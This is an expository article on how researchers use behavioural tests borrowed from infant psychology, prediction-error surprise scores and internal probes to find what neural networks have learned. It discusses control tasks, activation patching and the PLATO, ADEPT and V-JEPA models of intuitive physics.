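# Behavioural tests and internal probes for finding what a neural network has learned and where its competence ends

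## What behavioural tests and internal probes measure

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers. A training procedure repeatedly adjusts these numbers until the network's outputs fit a large body of examples. Nobody writes down the rules that the trained network follows, so researchers have to find out by experiment what it has learned. In behavioural tests, they give the network a task and record what it does, often using designs that psychologists first tried on infants and animals. With internal probes, they examine the numbers the network computes between input and output.

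A network can pass a test by learning the rule the testers had in mind, or by learning an easier rule that happens to give the same answers. Behavioural tests and internal probes both try to find out which rule it learned. For example, a network that sorts photographs of cows from photographs of camels may have learned the shapes of the animals, or it may have learned that cows stand on grass and camels on sand. Its scores on ordinary photographs would look the same either way, and the difference would only show when someone tested it on a photograph of a cow on a beach. Researchers call the grass-and-sand rule a shortcut.

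### Competence and performance

The vocabulary for this problem comes from linguistics. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that language in concrete situations. People forget, get distracted and make slips, so real speech is full of false starts and changes of plan mid-sentence. These errors don't show that the speakers don't know the grammar. Chomsky saw the linguist's job as working out, from this imperfect evidence, the system of rules that the speaker has mastered.

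In neural network research, competence is what a system has learned and can apply across the relevant conditions, and performance is what it does on a given test. This use of "competence" is looser than Chomsky's, which refers to an ideal speaker with no memory limits. The competence boundary is the point where reliable success turns into failure, for instance because a delay gets too long or a setting differs too much from the training data.

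Performance can understate competence. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of babies who drop their favourite toys. Poor control of their hands could explain this even if they know that unsupported objects fall. To test that knowledge without relying on hand control, psychologists showed infants puppet shows in which an object either rested on a support or floated in mid-air. The infants stared longer at the floating object.

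Removing an obstacle can also confirm that the knowledge is missing. Chimpanzees who grow up around English speakers don't learn to speak, but that might only mean that they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among humans and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax. Firestone thinks this result makes it safer to say that chimpanzees lack the competence for language. He wants researchers to test machines the same way. An image classifier may have to choose from a fixed list of labels while a person can answer freely. Researchers who ignore this difference will mistake the restriction on the classifier's answers for a gap in its knowledge. However, researchers can only remove obstacles that somebody has thought of, and a defender of the machine can always propose another.

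In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), the philosophers Harding and Sharadin propose that a model has a capability, roughly, when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". They put the word in quotation marks because they treat language models as non-agents. To test for a capability, someone has to choose a set of questions and a condition for success, and they can choose badly. In Harding and Sharadin's example, a man named Kevin claims he can tell real Ming vases from forgeries. If the examiners bring only Yuan vases, his score is evidence about the claim only to the extent that the two kinds of vase are alike. Psychologists call this the problem of construct validity. Harding and Sharadin add that a success condition could require the model to represent some property of the input internally, without concerning outputs at all. Evidence from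 inside a network is therefore relevant to what the network can do.

Both errors appeared when Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, tested three AI models from that year on 480 visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. The researchers also asked for the rule in words, then sorted the rules by hand into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in some other way, and those that were wrong.

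When the grids were given as text, with a digit for each colour, OpenAI's o3 got 75.6% of the puzzles right with moderate reasoning effort and access to Python. Human participants got 73%. But about 27% of o3's correct answers relied on unintended or wrong rules, compared with about 7% for the humans. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle of a row. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 got the right answer by finding the values that occurred least often, sorting them by digit, and returning the second smallest, even though the digits were arbitrary codes for colours.

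When the puzzles were shown as pictures instead of text, the accuracy of o3's grids understated how often it found the right rule. Only 29.2% of its grids were correct, while 40.0% of its rules captured the intended idea. On 480 puzzles that is roughly 140 correct grids and 192 good rules, so in at least fifty cases o3 stated the right rule but produced the wrong grid. It had Python for these puzzles, and without it the same model scored 5.6% on pictures.

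The comparison with people (27 against 7) is less certain than it looks. The human participants saw pictures, so they had no digit codes to exploit, and Beger and colleagues could not classify about 19% of the rules behind the humans' correct answers. It is also uncertain whether a model's stated rule describes how it got its answer. The rule matched the model's grid in over 90% of the cases the researchers examined, which is decent evidence, but a model could state a rule that fits its answer without having used that rule to produce it.

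### Violation of expectation in infants

Infants can't state a rule, so developmental psychologists had to find a measure that didn't depend on words or skilled hand movements. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget had noticed that infants under eight or nine months usually fail to search for an object they have just watched someone hide. He concluded that they lacked object permanence, the capacity to treat an object as still existing while it is out of sight. His critics suspected that the infants couldn't organise the search.

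In 1985 Renée Baillargeon and two colleagues tested infants by measuring how long they looked at events. *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm* (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024) describes the experiment in its survey of the method's history. The survey also defends the method, which Baillargeon helped to invent. Infants aged five and a half months first watched a screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until their interest dropped to a set level. This stage, called habituation, made the screen's motion familiar. The experimenters then put a box in the screen's path and showed two test events. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box, and stopped at 120 degrees, where it would have met the box. In the impossible event, it swung through the full 180 degrees as if the box were no longer there.

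The infants looked significantly longer at the impossible event. Baillargeon and her colleagues took this to mean that the infants represented the hidden box and expected it to stop the screen. Later work found the same effect in infants aged four and a half months, and in those aged three and a half months who habituated quickly.

The design is stronger because the infants had already watched the 180-degree swing many times. A preference for novelty alone should have drawn them to the 120-degree swing, but they preferred the 180-degree one. Experiments that compare the response to an impossible event with the response to a matched possible one are called violation-of-expectation (VoE) experiments.

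Critics have proposed simpler explanations. One is perceptual: infants look longer at the full swing because it contains more movement than the short one, and they like to watch movement. Another is familiarity. Infants who have not quite finished taking in an event during habituation sometimes prefer more of it to something new, so they may look longer at the 180-degree swing because they know it, without thinking about the box. Marshall Haith argued that researchers should exhaust perceptual explanations before crediting infants with reasoning, and Richard Bogartz and his colleagues argued for the familiarity explanation of the rotating-screen result in particular. Markus Paulus has more recently questioned whether psychologists should rely on the method at all.

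Margoni and colleagues accept that longer looking supports no conclusion about expectations until researchers have checked the plausible low-level alternatives, but they argue that good experiments include this check. In the rotating-screen experiment, the difference in looking time disappeared when the experimenters moved the box out of the screen's path or removed it. The full swing still had more movement, and the infants had still seen it many times, so neither the movement nor the familiarity can be enough to produce the effect.

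An experiment with toy rabbits is harder for the critics to explain. Infants of five and a half months watched a rabbit pass behind a screen with a window in its upper half. A short rabbit would stay below the window, but a tall one should have appeared in it and did not. The infants looked longer at the tall-rabbit event. Other infants first saw two tall rabbits, one on either side of the screen, as a hint that one rabbit went behind it and a different one came out. These infants looked equally long at both events. Both groups saw the same test events, so a purely perceptual account has trouble explaining why their looking differed. A familiarity account is slightly easier to defend, because the hint also changed what the infants had seen before the test.

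Failures on these tests are harder to interpret than successes. Margoni and colleagues list many reasons why an infant who has the relevant knowledge may show no surprise, including events that move too fast and sessions that last too long. In one experiment, infants of six and a half months watched a ball go into a short, wide container four times. They then showed no surprise when the ball went into a tall container half as wide as the ball, although infants of that age normally notice width. When the experimenters removed the container from the warm-up, the infants succeeded. The repetition had probably led them to apply the old answer to the new event.

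In a few studies, infants looked longer at the *expected* event. Margoni and colleagues tentatively suggest causes such as wariness of a character who has behaved badly, and they may well be right. But if researchers can explain longer, equal and shorter looking after the fact, they need to fix their predictions in advance. The rotating-screen and rabbit experiments hold up fairly well because their controls changed one thing and the looking times changed with it.

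### From looking time to prediction error

Many video networks predict what comes next. Since a network has no gaze to time, a researcher can instead measure its prediction error, which is the difference between the prediction and what the video then shows. Depending on the network, the prediction may be of the next frame's pixels or of a more compressed description of the frame. One simple way to score a whole video is to average the error across its frames, giving E.

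Raw error is a poor measure of surprise at a physical violation. Leaves blowing in the wind are hard to predict and perfectly possible. The remedy is the one Baillargeon used: show a matched pair of events and compare. The surprise score for a pair is then

S = E(impossible) − E(possible).

Suppose a ball rolls behind a screen in two matched videos, then reappears in the possible one and vanishes in the impossible one. If the network's average error is 0.30 on the possible video and 0.42 on the impossible one (all numbers here are invented), then S = 0.42 − 0.30 = 0.12. The positive score means that the vanishing raised the error. In a second pair, with a busy, flickering background, the errors are 0.91 for the possible video and 0.90 for the impossible one, so S = −0.01. The network predicted both of these videos much worse than the first pair, but the violation did not raise the error.

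With many pairs, researchers can report the average of S or the share of pairs in which S is above zero. That share should be near 50% for a network that is insensitive to the violations. If a violation lasts for only three frames of a hundred-frame video, averaging the error over all frames can hide it, so a researcher might instead use the largest error or the error in a short window around the event.

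Networks are easier to test than infants because they don't get tired or fussy, but the critics' perceptual and familiarity explanations still apply. A network might respond differently to the impossible video because the video contains an odd-looking jump in the pixels, or merely because it looks less like the training videos. Matching has to address both explanations, and researchers have tried to build it into VoE tests for networks, such as the one for PLATO, a model that learned from simulated videos of moving objects.

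### Activations and linear probes

A surprise score measures how far off a prediction was, but not what the network computed to reach it. To study that computation, researchers examine the network's layers. Each layer transforms a list of numbers and passes the result to the next layer. These intermediate numbers are called activations. For one input at one layer, they form a vector **h** with perhaps several hundred or several thousand entries.

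A probe is a small model that researchers train to read some property from **h**. Suppose the property is whether a ball is currently behind the screen. The researchers run many labelled videos through the network and store the activations, while leaving the network itself frozen. Then they fit a weight for each entry of **h**, plus a constant, so that

score = **w** · **h** + b

comes out positive when the ball is behind the screen and negative when it isn't. This is a linear probe. Geometrically it looks for a flat surface that divides the ball-hidden activations from the rest. The researchers finally measure its accuracy on videos that they held back from training. More elaborate probes, called multilayer perceptrons or MLPs, put one or more extra layers between **h** and the answer, and so can find properties that no flat surface separates.

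High accuracy does not by itself show that the network has learned where the ball is, because the probe is also trained. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out that as long as the activations preserve the information in the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. The probe may therefore have learned to locate the ball even if the network has not.

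Hewitt and Liang worked with language, where the usual task is to label each word with its part of speech. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example that a probe can memorise that the vector for "walk" goes with the label "verb", and score well without using anything about the word's role in the sentence. To measure how much a probe can memorise, Hewitt and Liang gave it a control task. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 parts of speech, kept that label wherever the word appeared, and trained the probe again on the random labels.

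The fixed label is what makes the control informative. If every single occurrence of a word drew a fresh random label, no probe could do better than chance on new sentences. With one label per word, a probe can succeed on new sentences, but only by recognising the word and remembering its label. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

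In an invented example with the hidden ball, the videos come from 200 scenes, each with many clips. A linear probe detects the hidden ball with 91% accuracy. The researchers then toss a coin for each scene, give all its clips the resulting label, and train the same kind of probe on those labels. It reaches 63% on new clips from the same scenes, so its selectivity is 91 − 63 = 28 percentage points. A larger probe gets 93% on the ball and 89% on the coin-toss labels, for a selectivity of 4 points. The larger probe is more accurate on the ball, but it is so good at memorising scenes that its accuracy is much weaker evidence about the network.

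Hewitt and Liang's real results have this shape. They probed the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Replacing the linear probe with the large MLP raised accuracy by a tenth of a point on the real task and by more than 21 points on the nonsense task. Shrinking the MLP to ten hidden units restored much of the selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task. Dropout, a common way to restrain a network by randomly switching off units during training, did not reliably improve selectivity.

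The large MLP's low selectivity in the table means that this MLP is a poor tool for testing whether ELMo encodes parts of speech. It doesn't mean that ELMo lacks that information, since the linear probe reads the same activations.

Other researchers soon criticised control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random labels are unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same label, so the best possible solver simply memorises the label of each word and guesses the most frequent label for words it has never seen. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a method that replaces the separate classifier with a prompt to the model. Other tests in the paper had suggested that this method was the least prone to learning the task by itself, but it scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its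 real score, which would make it the least selective method compared. The paper traces the contradiction to the assumption behind control tasks that only the probe can learn random labels, with no help from the representation. That assumption is doubtful, because activations that make a word easy to identify also make its random label easy to learn.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces a probe's accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. Memorising the labels requires a long message, so the measure reflects how hard a property is to extract as well as how accurately the probe finally predicts it.

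Despite the criticism, a recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still presents the control-task subtraction as the standard check and takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. This slightly overstates the evidence, because high selectivity only counts against the possibility that the probe memorised item identities. Other shortcuts need other controls.

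Current work sometimes includes controls. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will work when the researchers copy them into another run. Early states work more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by telling early from late. One control therefore gives every position in the chain its own random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which position can't tell apart. All 50 of the main probes beat the shuffled control, so position alone doesn't explain their performance. The average margin was 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.

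### Representation maps

A probe tests for a property the researcher has already thought of, while representation maps give a broader view of how activations are arranged. A t-SNE plot shows vectors with hundreds of entries as points on a page, keeping close neighbours close where possible. If videos with a hidden ball form a clump, the activations probably distinguish them from other videos, but the sizes of clumps and the gaps between them can be artefacts of the method. A similarity matrix has a row and a column for each input, and each cell records how alike two inputs' activations are. Researchers can compare the matrices of two networks even when the networks have different numbers of units. A layer chart plots a measure, often probe accuracy, against depth to show where in the network a property becomes readable. The result can depend on the measure. In ELMo, Hewitt and Liang's linear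 probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), possibly because the first layer makes each word's identity easier to pick out. Studies of networks whose internal workings are already known have found that both probes and maps can mislead.

### Interventions

Even a reliable probe shows only that an internal state correlates with a feature, which isn't enough to establish that the state represents it. In *Representation in large language models*, the philosopher Cameron Yetman (2025) holds that four conditions are jointly sufficient for representation: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Yetman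 leaves open whether all four are necessary.

Probes mainly test whether an internal state carries information about something. This information can be measured as mutual information, I(X,Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. Suppose a ball is hidden in half of all frames, so the uncertainty about whether it is hidden is 1 bit. If an internal state indicates the right answer 90% of the time, both when the ball is hidden and when it is visible, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, and the state carries about 0.53 bits. This calculation does not depend on whether the network uses the state.

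Yetman illustrates this with a map of Toronto. The map carries information about the city's streets and about the ink the printer had in stock. Someone who navigates with it uses the information about the streets but not about the ink. The map would carry the same street information even if its owner only used it to mop up milk. Yetman also considers a person who lines the map up the wrong way round and gets lost every time. That person is still using the map, so an internal representation can be present and in use even when a system consistently fails.

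Researchers test whether a network uses the information it contains by changing its activations or disabling a component and seeing whether its behaviour changes as predicted. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes the most common technique, activation patching. A researcher runs a language model on a sentence about where the Eiffel Tower is and saves one component's activations. The researcher then runs the model on a sentence about where the Colosseum is and, partway through, replaces that component's activations with the saved ones. If the model's answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the component has a causal role in producing the answer. In the reverse experiment, the researcher damages a component during a run that would otherwise succeed, to test whether the model needs it.

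To test the probe for the ball behind the screen, a researcher can take a video in which nothing is behind the screen, push the activations in the direction given by the probe's weights **w**, which the probe reads as "ball hidden", and look at the frames the network then predicts. If a ball rolls out from behind the screen in those frames, the network's predictions depend on that direction in the way the probe's label implies. A push of the same size in a random direction serves as the control, since a large enough disturbance will change almost any output. If the predicted frames stay the same, the result is harder to interpret, because the network may never use the information, or it may keep a second copy in a component that the researcher didn't change.

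## PLATO: infant surprise tests applied to a network

Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind applied the infant method to neural networks in *Probing Physics Knowledge Using Tools from Developmental Psychology* (2018). They used matched videos because raw prediction error is hard to interpret. A network may have learned that a hidden cube stays where it is but still place it slightly wrong, and the same mistake produces a larger pixel error if the cube is large.

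The network represented each frame with 256 numbers. It computed a probability distribution over these numbers from the earlier frames (the prior), then a revised one after the new frame arrived (the posterior). Piloto and colleagues defined surprise as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two, which is zero when the new frame leaves the distribution unchanged and grows with the size of the revision. If the prior and posterior for a single number are both bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, the divergence is half the square of the shift in the mean, so a shift of 0.2 gives 0.02 and a shift of 3 gives 4.5. The team chose this measure because earlier research had found that it predicts how long people look at something.

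The researchers trained a separate network for each of five physical concepts and tested each one on 8,000 pairs of videos. Average surprise was higher for the impossible videos for all five. A single network trained on all the concepts at once failed only on containment, where a cube stays behind on the floor when its container moves away. However, the training videos showed much the same set-ups as the tests, such as planks falling on cubes and balls rolling behind pillars, so the networks didn't have to generalise very far.

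Piloto and colleagues also made t-SNE maps of the network's activations during four plank videos, which combined two beginnings with two endings. Videos with the same ending finished close together in the map of the priors, however they had started, but stayed apart in the map of the network's memory. Even after the pictures had become identical, the memory apparently still held a record of whether a cube had been there, which fits the surprise result. But the maps cover only four videos, and nobody intervened on the memory to see whether the predictions depended on that record.

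### The Physical Concepts videos

Four years later, Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues (2022), in *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology*, presented a model called PLATO (Physics Learning through Auto-encoding and Tracking Objects). With it they released a new dataset, Physical Concepts. Its 300,000 training videos show simulated objects that roll, collide, fall into containers or pass out of sight behind a curtain, but never the specific events in the tests. The tests cover five concepts, each with its own kind of impossible event:

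- **Continuity** (objects follow an unbroken path): a ball rolls behind one pillar and comes out from behind another without crossing the gap between them.
- **Object persistence** (objects don't vanish): a plank falls onto a cube and ends up flat on the floor.
- **Solidity** (objects don't pass through each other): a tall block drops into a container and sinks through the bottom.
- **Unchangeableness** (objects keep their features): a curtain comes down in front of a row of objects and rises on a different arrangement.
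- **Directional inertia**: a ball rolls at an angle into a heavy block and comes back the way it came, when it should have glanced off.

For each concept there are 5,000 sets of four videos, two possible and two impossible. A set for object persistence looks like this:

| Video | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Possible 1 | Plank falls towards a cube | Plank rests on the cube at an angle |
| Possible 2 | Plank falls towards an empty floor | Plank lies flat |
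| Impossible 1 | Plank falls towards a cube | Plank lies flat |
| Impossible 2 | Plank falls towards an empty floor | Plank rests at an angle |

The researchers simulated the two possible videos to share one frame, in which the plank hides the place where one video has the cube and the other doesn't. They then cut both videos at that frame and swapped the endings. As a result, every frame and every pair of neighbouring frames appears exactly as often in the possible videos as in the impossible ones, so there is no odd-looking jump for a network to react to.

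An example with invented numbers shows how this cancels low-level differences. Suppose a network predicts the next frame from the current one alone. Its total error is 20 for the start with the cube, 12 for the start with the empty floor, 30 for the angled ending and 18 for the flat one. The possible videos give (20 + 30) + (12 + 18) = 80, and the impossible ones give (20 + 18) + (12 + 30) = 80. The angled plank is harder to predict, but it appears in one possible video and one impossible video, so it adds the same error to both totals.

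Now suppose that another network also remembers the start. Its errors are the same on the possible videos, but the flat ending costs it 26 after a cube, and the angled ending costs it 34 after an empty floor. Its impossible total is (20 + 26) + (12 + 34) = 92. Because 92 is more than 80, the set counts as correct. To measure the size of the effect, Piloto and colleagues used relative surprise:

relative surprise = (impossible − possible) / (impossible + possible),

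which here is 12/172, or about 0.07. Accuracy is the share of sets that count as correct.

To check the matching, the researchers replaced PLATO's predictor with a rule that repeats the current frame, and found no systematic bias in the videos. They acknowledge that the unchangeableness test has a different weakness. Its impossible videos swap objects behind the curtain, so a viewer could also conclude that the objects had moved there by themselves.

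### How PLATO arrives at a surprise score

PLATO processes a video one object at a time.

1. Each frame comes with object masks, which mark the pixels that belong to each object. There are eight masks per frame, some of them empty, and the floor counts as an object. The simulator supplies them in the same order throughout the video, so PLATO also receives the information about which object is which from frame to frame.
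2. A perception module compresses the visible part of each object into an object code of 16 numbers. It learned to do this by reconstructing single images from the codes. When the researchers varied one number at a time, the reconstructed object often changed in some recognisable way, such as its shape or its height off the ground.
3. A dynamics predictor takes all the codes so far and predicts each object's code in the next frame. It keeps a separate running memory for every object (in a kind of network called an LSTM) and computes how each object affects every other.
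4. The perception module turns the predicted codes back into a picture. The squared differences between its pixels and those of the real frame, summed over the whole video, are PLATO's surprise.

This is prediction error in pixels, whereas the 2018 score measured a change in the network's internal distribution. Piloto and colleagues didn't compare the codes directly because the codes for empty masks vary so much at random that they would have outweighed the rest.

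### Results by concept

To test whether the object codes mattered, the team built "flat" models that describe the whole scene with a single code and receive no information from the masks. The table gives averages over five training runs for PLATO and for the stronger flat model. This flat model had 128 numbers per frame, as many as PLATO's eight codes together, and its predictor had about four million more adjustable parameters than PLATO's.

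| Concept | PLATO accuracy (%) | Flat accuracy (%) | PLATO relative surprise | Flat relative surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity | 89.1 | 70.5 | 0.044 | 0.009 |
| Directional inertia | 72.7 | 69.4 | 0.017 | 0.012 |
| Solidity | 71.9 | 50.3 | 0.009 | 0.0001 |
| Object persistence | 67.8 | 50.9 | 0.034 | −0.00004 |
| Unchangeableness | 65.6 | 49.3 | 0.007 | 0.0001 |

PLATO was reliably above chance on all five concepts, but the effects were small. A relative surprise of 0.044 means about 9% more error on the impossible videos, and 0.007 means about 1.4% more. On unchangeableness, PLATO got roughly a third of the sets wrong.

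The case for object codes is strong for solidity, object persistence and unchangeableness, where the flat model performed at chance, but much weaker for directional inertia. On that test the flat model's runs varied so much (a standard deviation of 20 points) that its average isn't reliably above chance, but the same average and spread imply that at least one run scored higher than PLATO's 72.7%. Directional inertia is also the only test in which the crucial event happens in full view, so object codes may matter most when a network has to keep track of something hidden from view.

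PLATO also had trouble with objects that stayed out of sight for long periods. Its two lowest accuracies are on object persistence and unchangeableness, the concepts with the longest occlusions. When Piloto and colleagues removed the running memory from the predictor, the model did poorly on these two in particular, even though it still received the codes from every earlier frame. This suggests that the limit of PLATO's competence depends on how long an object stays hidden, but the five tests differ in many other ways, and the team didn't vary the length of occlusion within any one test.

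The timing of the errors supports the team's interpretation. PLATO's relative surprise rose when the videos became impossible, with a steep peak when the ball failed to appear between the pillars and a slower climb as the curtain lifted. Timing doesn't show which part of the picture the error came from. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) later examined that question in other models, using the same videos.

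PLATO's dynamics predictor seemed to need little training. With the predictor trained on 50,000 videos, or about 28 hours at two seconds each, PLATO averaged 75.2% across the concepts, compared with 72.4% with all 300,000. With 10,000 videos the average was 64.4%, but the three runs varied too much to rule out chance. The perception module had already trained on images from all 300,000 videos, so PLATO as a whole had drawn on about 167 hours of video.

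### The supplied masks

One objection is that the masks give PLATO part of the answer. Infants have to work out for themselves where one object stops and the next begins, and whether the ball that comes out from behind a pillar is the one that went in, but PLATO gets both from the simulator. When the plank covers the cube, the cube's mask goes blank, but its place in the predictor's memory stays reserved, so the predictor has little left to learn in order to predict that the cube still exists.

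Piloto and colleagues concede that this is privileged information, but argue that it can't explain the results on its own, because PLATO with an untrained predictor had the same masks and scored 50.4%. They also cite an earlier model from another group that received masks but didn't compute relations between objects, and showed no VoE effects. They add that recent methods can find and track objects without supplied masks, and could in principle replace the simulator in this role.

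The untrained predictor is weak evidence about how much the masks contribute once training has begun, because a predictor with random settings would score about 50% however much useful information it received. The flat models can't isolate the masks' contribution either, because they lack the object codes as well as the masks. A better test would be to train PLATO with masks that it had to discover for itself, which the team left for future work. Their more careful conclusion is that visual learning is enough to acquire these concepts *if* object-level representations are already available. Some psychologists would find that realistic. Susan Hespos, a psychologist who wrote a commentary on the paper, said in Scientific American's *AI Learns What an Infant Knows about the Physical World* that babies are born with imperfect knowledge and elaborate it through experience, as PLATO does. Researchers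 later used V-JEPA, a video model with no built-in objects, to study whether a network needs them.

### Transfer, and a model with physics built in

Piloto and colleagues tested PLATO on unfamiliar objects using videos made for ADEPT, a model that starts with much more knowledge than PLATO. Smith, Mei and colleagues gave ADEPT a ready-made physics engine, the kind of software that moves objects in video games (*Modeling Expectation Violation in Intuitive Physics with Coarse Probabilistic Object Representations*, 2019). A trained network first reduces the scene to rough shapes, with thin slabs for screens and ellipsoids for everything else. ADEPT keeps many weighted guesses about where the objects are, moves each guess forward with the physics engine, and gives more weight to the guesses that fit the next frame. Its surprise is high when the next frame was improbable under all the guesses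 together, and a video's score is the highest surprise reached at any moment.

ADEPT ordered 79% of impossible–possible pairs correctly across eight kinds of event, against 47% to 63% for three networks without explicit objects. Smith and colleagues also asked 60 people to rate some of the videos, and ADEPT came close to human performance on six of the eight kinds of event. Its failures came partly from the rough shapes. In one video, an object ended up on the wrong side of a wall, and ADEPT treated this as a small measurement error because the distance was short. ADEPT's results show how well physical simulation can do on these tests, but not that a network can learn the physics, because its designers supplied it.

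PLATO could handle three of the eight kinds of event in the ADEPT videos, which included rabbits, bowling pins and a version of Baillargeon's rotating screen. Without retraining, it scored 76.5% on a ball that passes through a wall, 79.0% on a short version of the rotating screen, and 96.5% on a long version in which the screen also swings back to reveal the object. This is good evidence that PLATO's predictions didn't depend on the exact shapes in its training videos. But ADEPT's possible and impossible videos aren't matched frame by frame, as those in Physical Concepts are. The screen swings further in the impossible event, so some of PLATO's extra error could come from the extra movement. Critics made the same objection to Baillargeon's experiment with infants.

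### Do networks learn in the order children do?

PLATO's scores describe a network after training. Infants learn physical rules in a fairly regular order, and *The Acquisition of Physical Knowledge in Generative Neural Networks* tested whether a network learns them in the same order. Schulze Buschoff, Schulz and Binz (2023) used a general-purpose video prediction model with no object codes or masks, and generated 100,000 training videos for each of three kinds of event: blocks supporting one another, objects passing behind screens, and collisions.

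They examined two ideas about how children develop. If development resembles the gradual optimisation of a network, then checkpoints from successive stages of training should pass the tests in the order children do. The researchers therefore tested the model after every epoch (one pass through the training videos), for 180 epochs. If development instead consists of knowledge structures growing more complex, the order should appear across fully trained models of increasing capacity. They controlled capacity with a number called β in the training objective:

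loss = reconstruction error + β × KL(posterior ‖ prior).

A high β penalizes the model for storing information about a frame, so lowering β from 8 to 1 lets it store more. For each physical rule, the researchers measured the share of 80 test pairs in which the impossible video produced higher surprise on most frames.

Infants learn the rules of support in a well-documented order. At three months, they expect a block to stay up if it touches another block at all. At about five months, they expect it to stay up only if it is on top. They consider how far the blocks overlap at six and a half months, and the blocks' shapes at twelve and a half months. The model learned three of these four rules, all at roughly the same rate. The shape rule, which children learn last, had the second-highest final score. The model also learned all three rules for objects behind screens at about the same time, although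 infants learn them one after another between two and a half and three and a half months. Changing β didn't produce the children's order for either kind of event.

Collisions are the most informative case because children go through stages of getting them wrong. They first expect a moving object to push a stationary one the same distance whatever their sizes. At around eight months, they start to treat tall upright objects as immovable. The model showed neither error at any stage of training. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues think the absence of the second error is unsurprising, because most upright objects a crawling baby meets are walls and furniture, and the model's training included neither.

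The result is evidence against a simple match between training and child development, but only for this model and these videos. The published training curves average over about ten epochs of 99,000 videos each, so a brief ordering early in training would be hard to see. An earlier study by Binz and Endres (2019) found the children's order for support and for objects behind screens. It used simpler networks, two-dimensional scenes and labels that gave the right answers, and it varied the complexity of the networks' weights. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues do not establish which of these differences matters.

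Their model's success without object codes seems to contradict the PLATO results. The likely explanation is that Schulze Buschoff and colleagues trained and tested their model on the same kinds of event, while PLATO was tested on kinds that were absent from its training. Piloto and colleagues mention informally that in their preliminary work, the advantage of object codes was considerably smaller when the training videos resembled the tests.

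Schulze Buschoff and colleagues also made a t-SNE map of the model's activations for the support videos. By the end of the videos, the activations for possible and impossible versions had separated clearly for rules the model had learned, and less for rules it handled less well. The researchers call this analysis rudimentary. It is weaker evidence than the 2018 map of PLATO's predecessor because the possible and impossible support videos end with different pictures, which could be enough to make the activations differ.

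They proposed training on SAYCam, a collection of videos from cameras worn by infants, hoping that a model might pick up the bias about upright objects. Another group has since trained a V-JEPA model on SAYCam and, according to Xu and Cai, reported limited performance on IntPhys 2, a VoE test with more complex scenes.

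## V-JEPA: surprise at impossible events after training on natural video

PLATO received its object masks from a simulator, so its results didn't show whether a network without them could pass the same kind of test. Researchers at Meta tested this with V-JEPA (Video Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture), which has no built-in object codes and learns from ordinary videos of people cooking, playing sports and handling things. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) report that V-JEPA's prediction error was higher for the impossible video in 98% of the pairs in IntPhys, a benchmark of simulated events. Four months later, several of the same researchers released a harder benchmark, IntPhys 2. V-JEPA got about 54% of those pairs right, compared with 50% for guessing.

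### Predicting representations instead of pixels

During training, V-JEPA fills in the missing parts of short clips, each 16 frames long and about three seconds in length.

1. The training program covers several blocks of the picture. Each block stays covered for the whole clip, so the model can't copy the missing part from a neighbouring frame.
2. An encoder, f, turns the visible part into activations, which serve as its representation.
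3. A second encoder, g, processes the complete clip, and so produces a representation of the hidden part too.
4. A predictor, p, takes the output of f and predicts what g computed for the hidden part.

Training adjusts f and p to reduce

loss = ‖p(f(visible part)) − g(hidden part)‖₁,

which adds up the absolute differences between the predicted numbers and the target numbers.

This loss would be zero if both encoders gave every video the same representation, but that representation would be useless. To make this outcome less likely, training updates g only by setting its weights to a moving average of f's weights, so the targets change slowly.

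A model that predicts pixels has to predict the exact position of every leaf on a windy day. V-JEPA's encoder can leave those positions out of the representation, so the predictor doesn't have to predict them. Garrido and colleagues hypothesized that the representation would still capture objects and how they move, because those are predictable.

### How the researchers score surprise

For the tests, the researchers froze the trained model, gave it the first few frames of a short window of video, and had it predict the rest. The surprise at time t is

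S_t = ‖p(f(C frames starting at t)) − g(the next M frames)‖₁,

where C is the context length and M is the number of frames to predict. The window then moves forward two frames and the calculation repeats. In this section, a surprise score is this error in representation space, averaged over the video or taken at its highest point.

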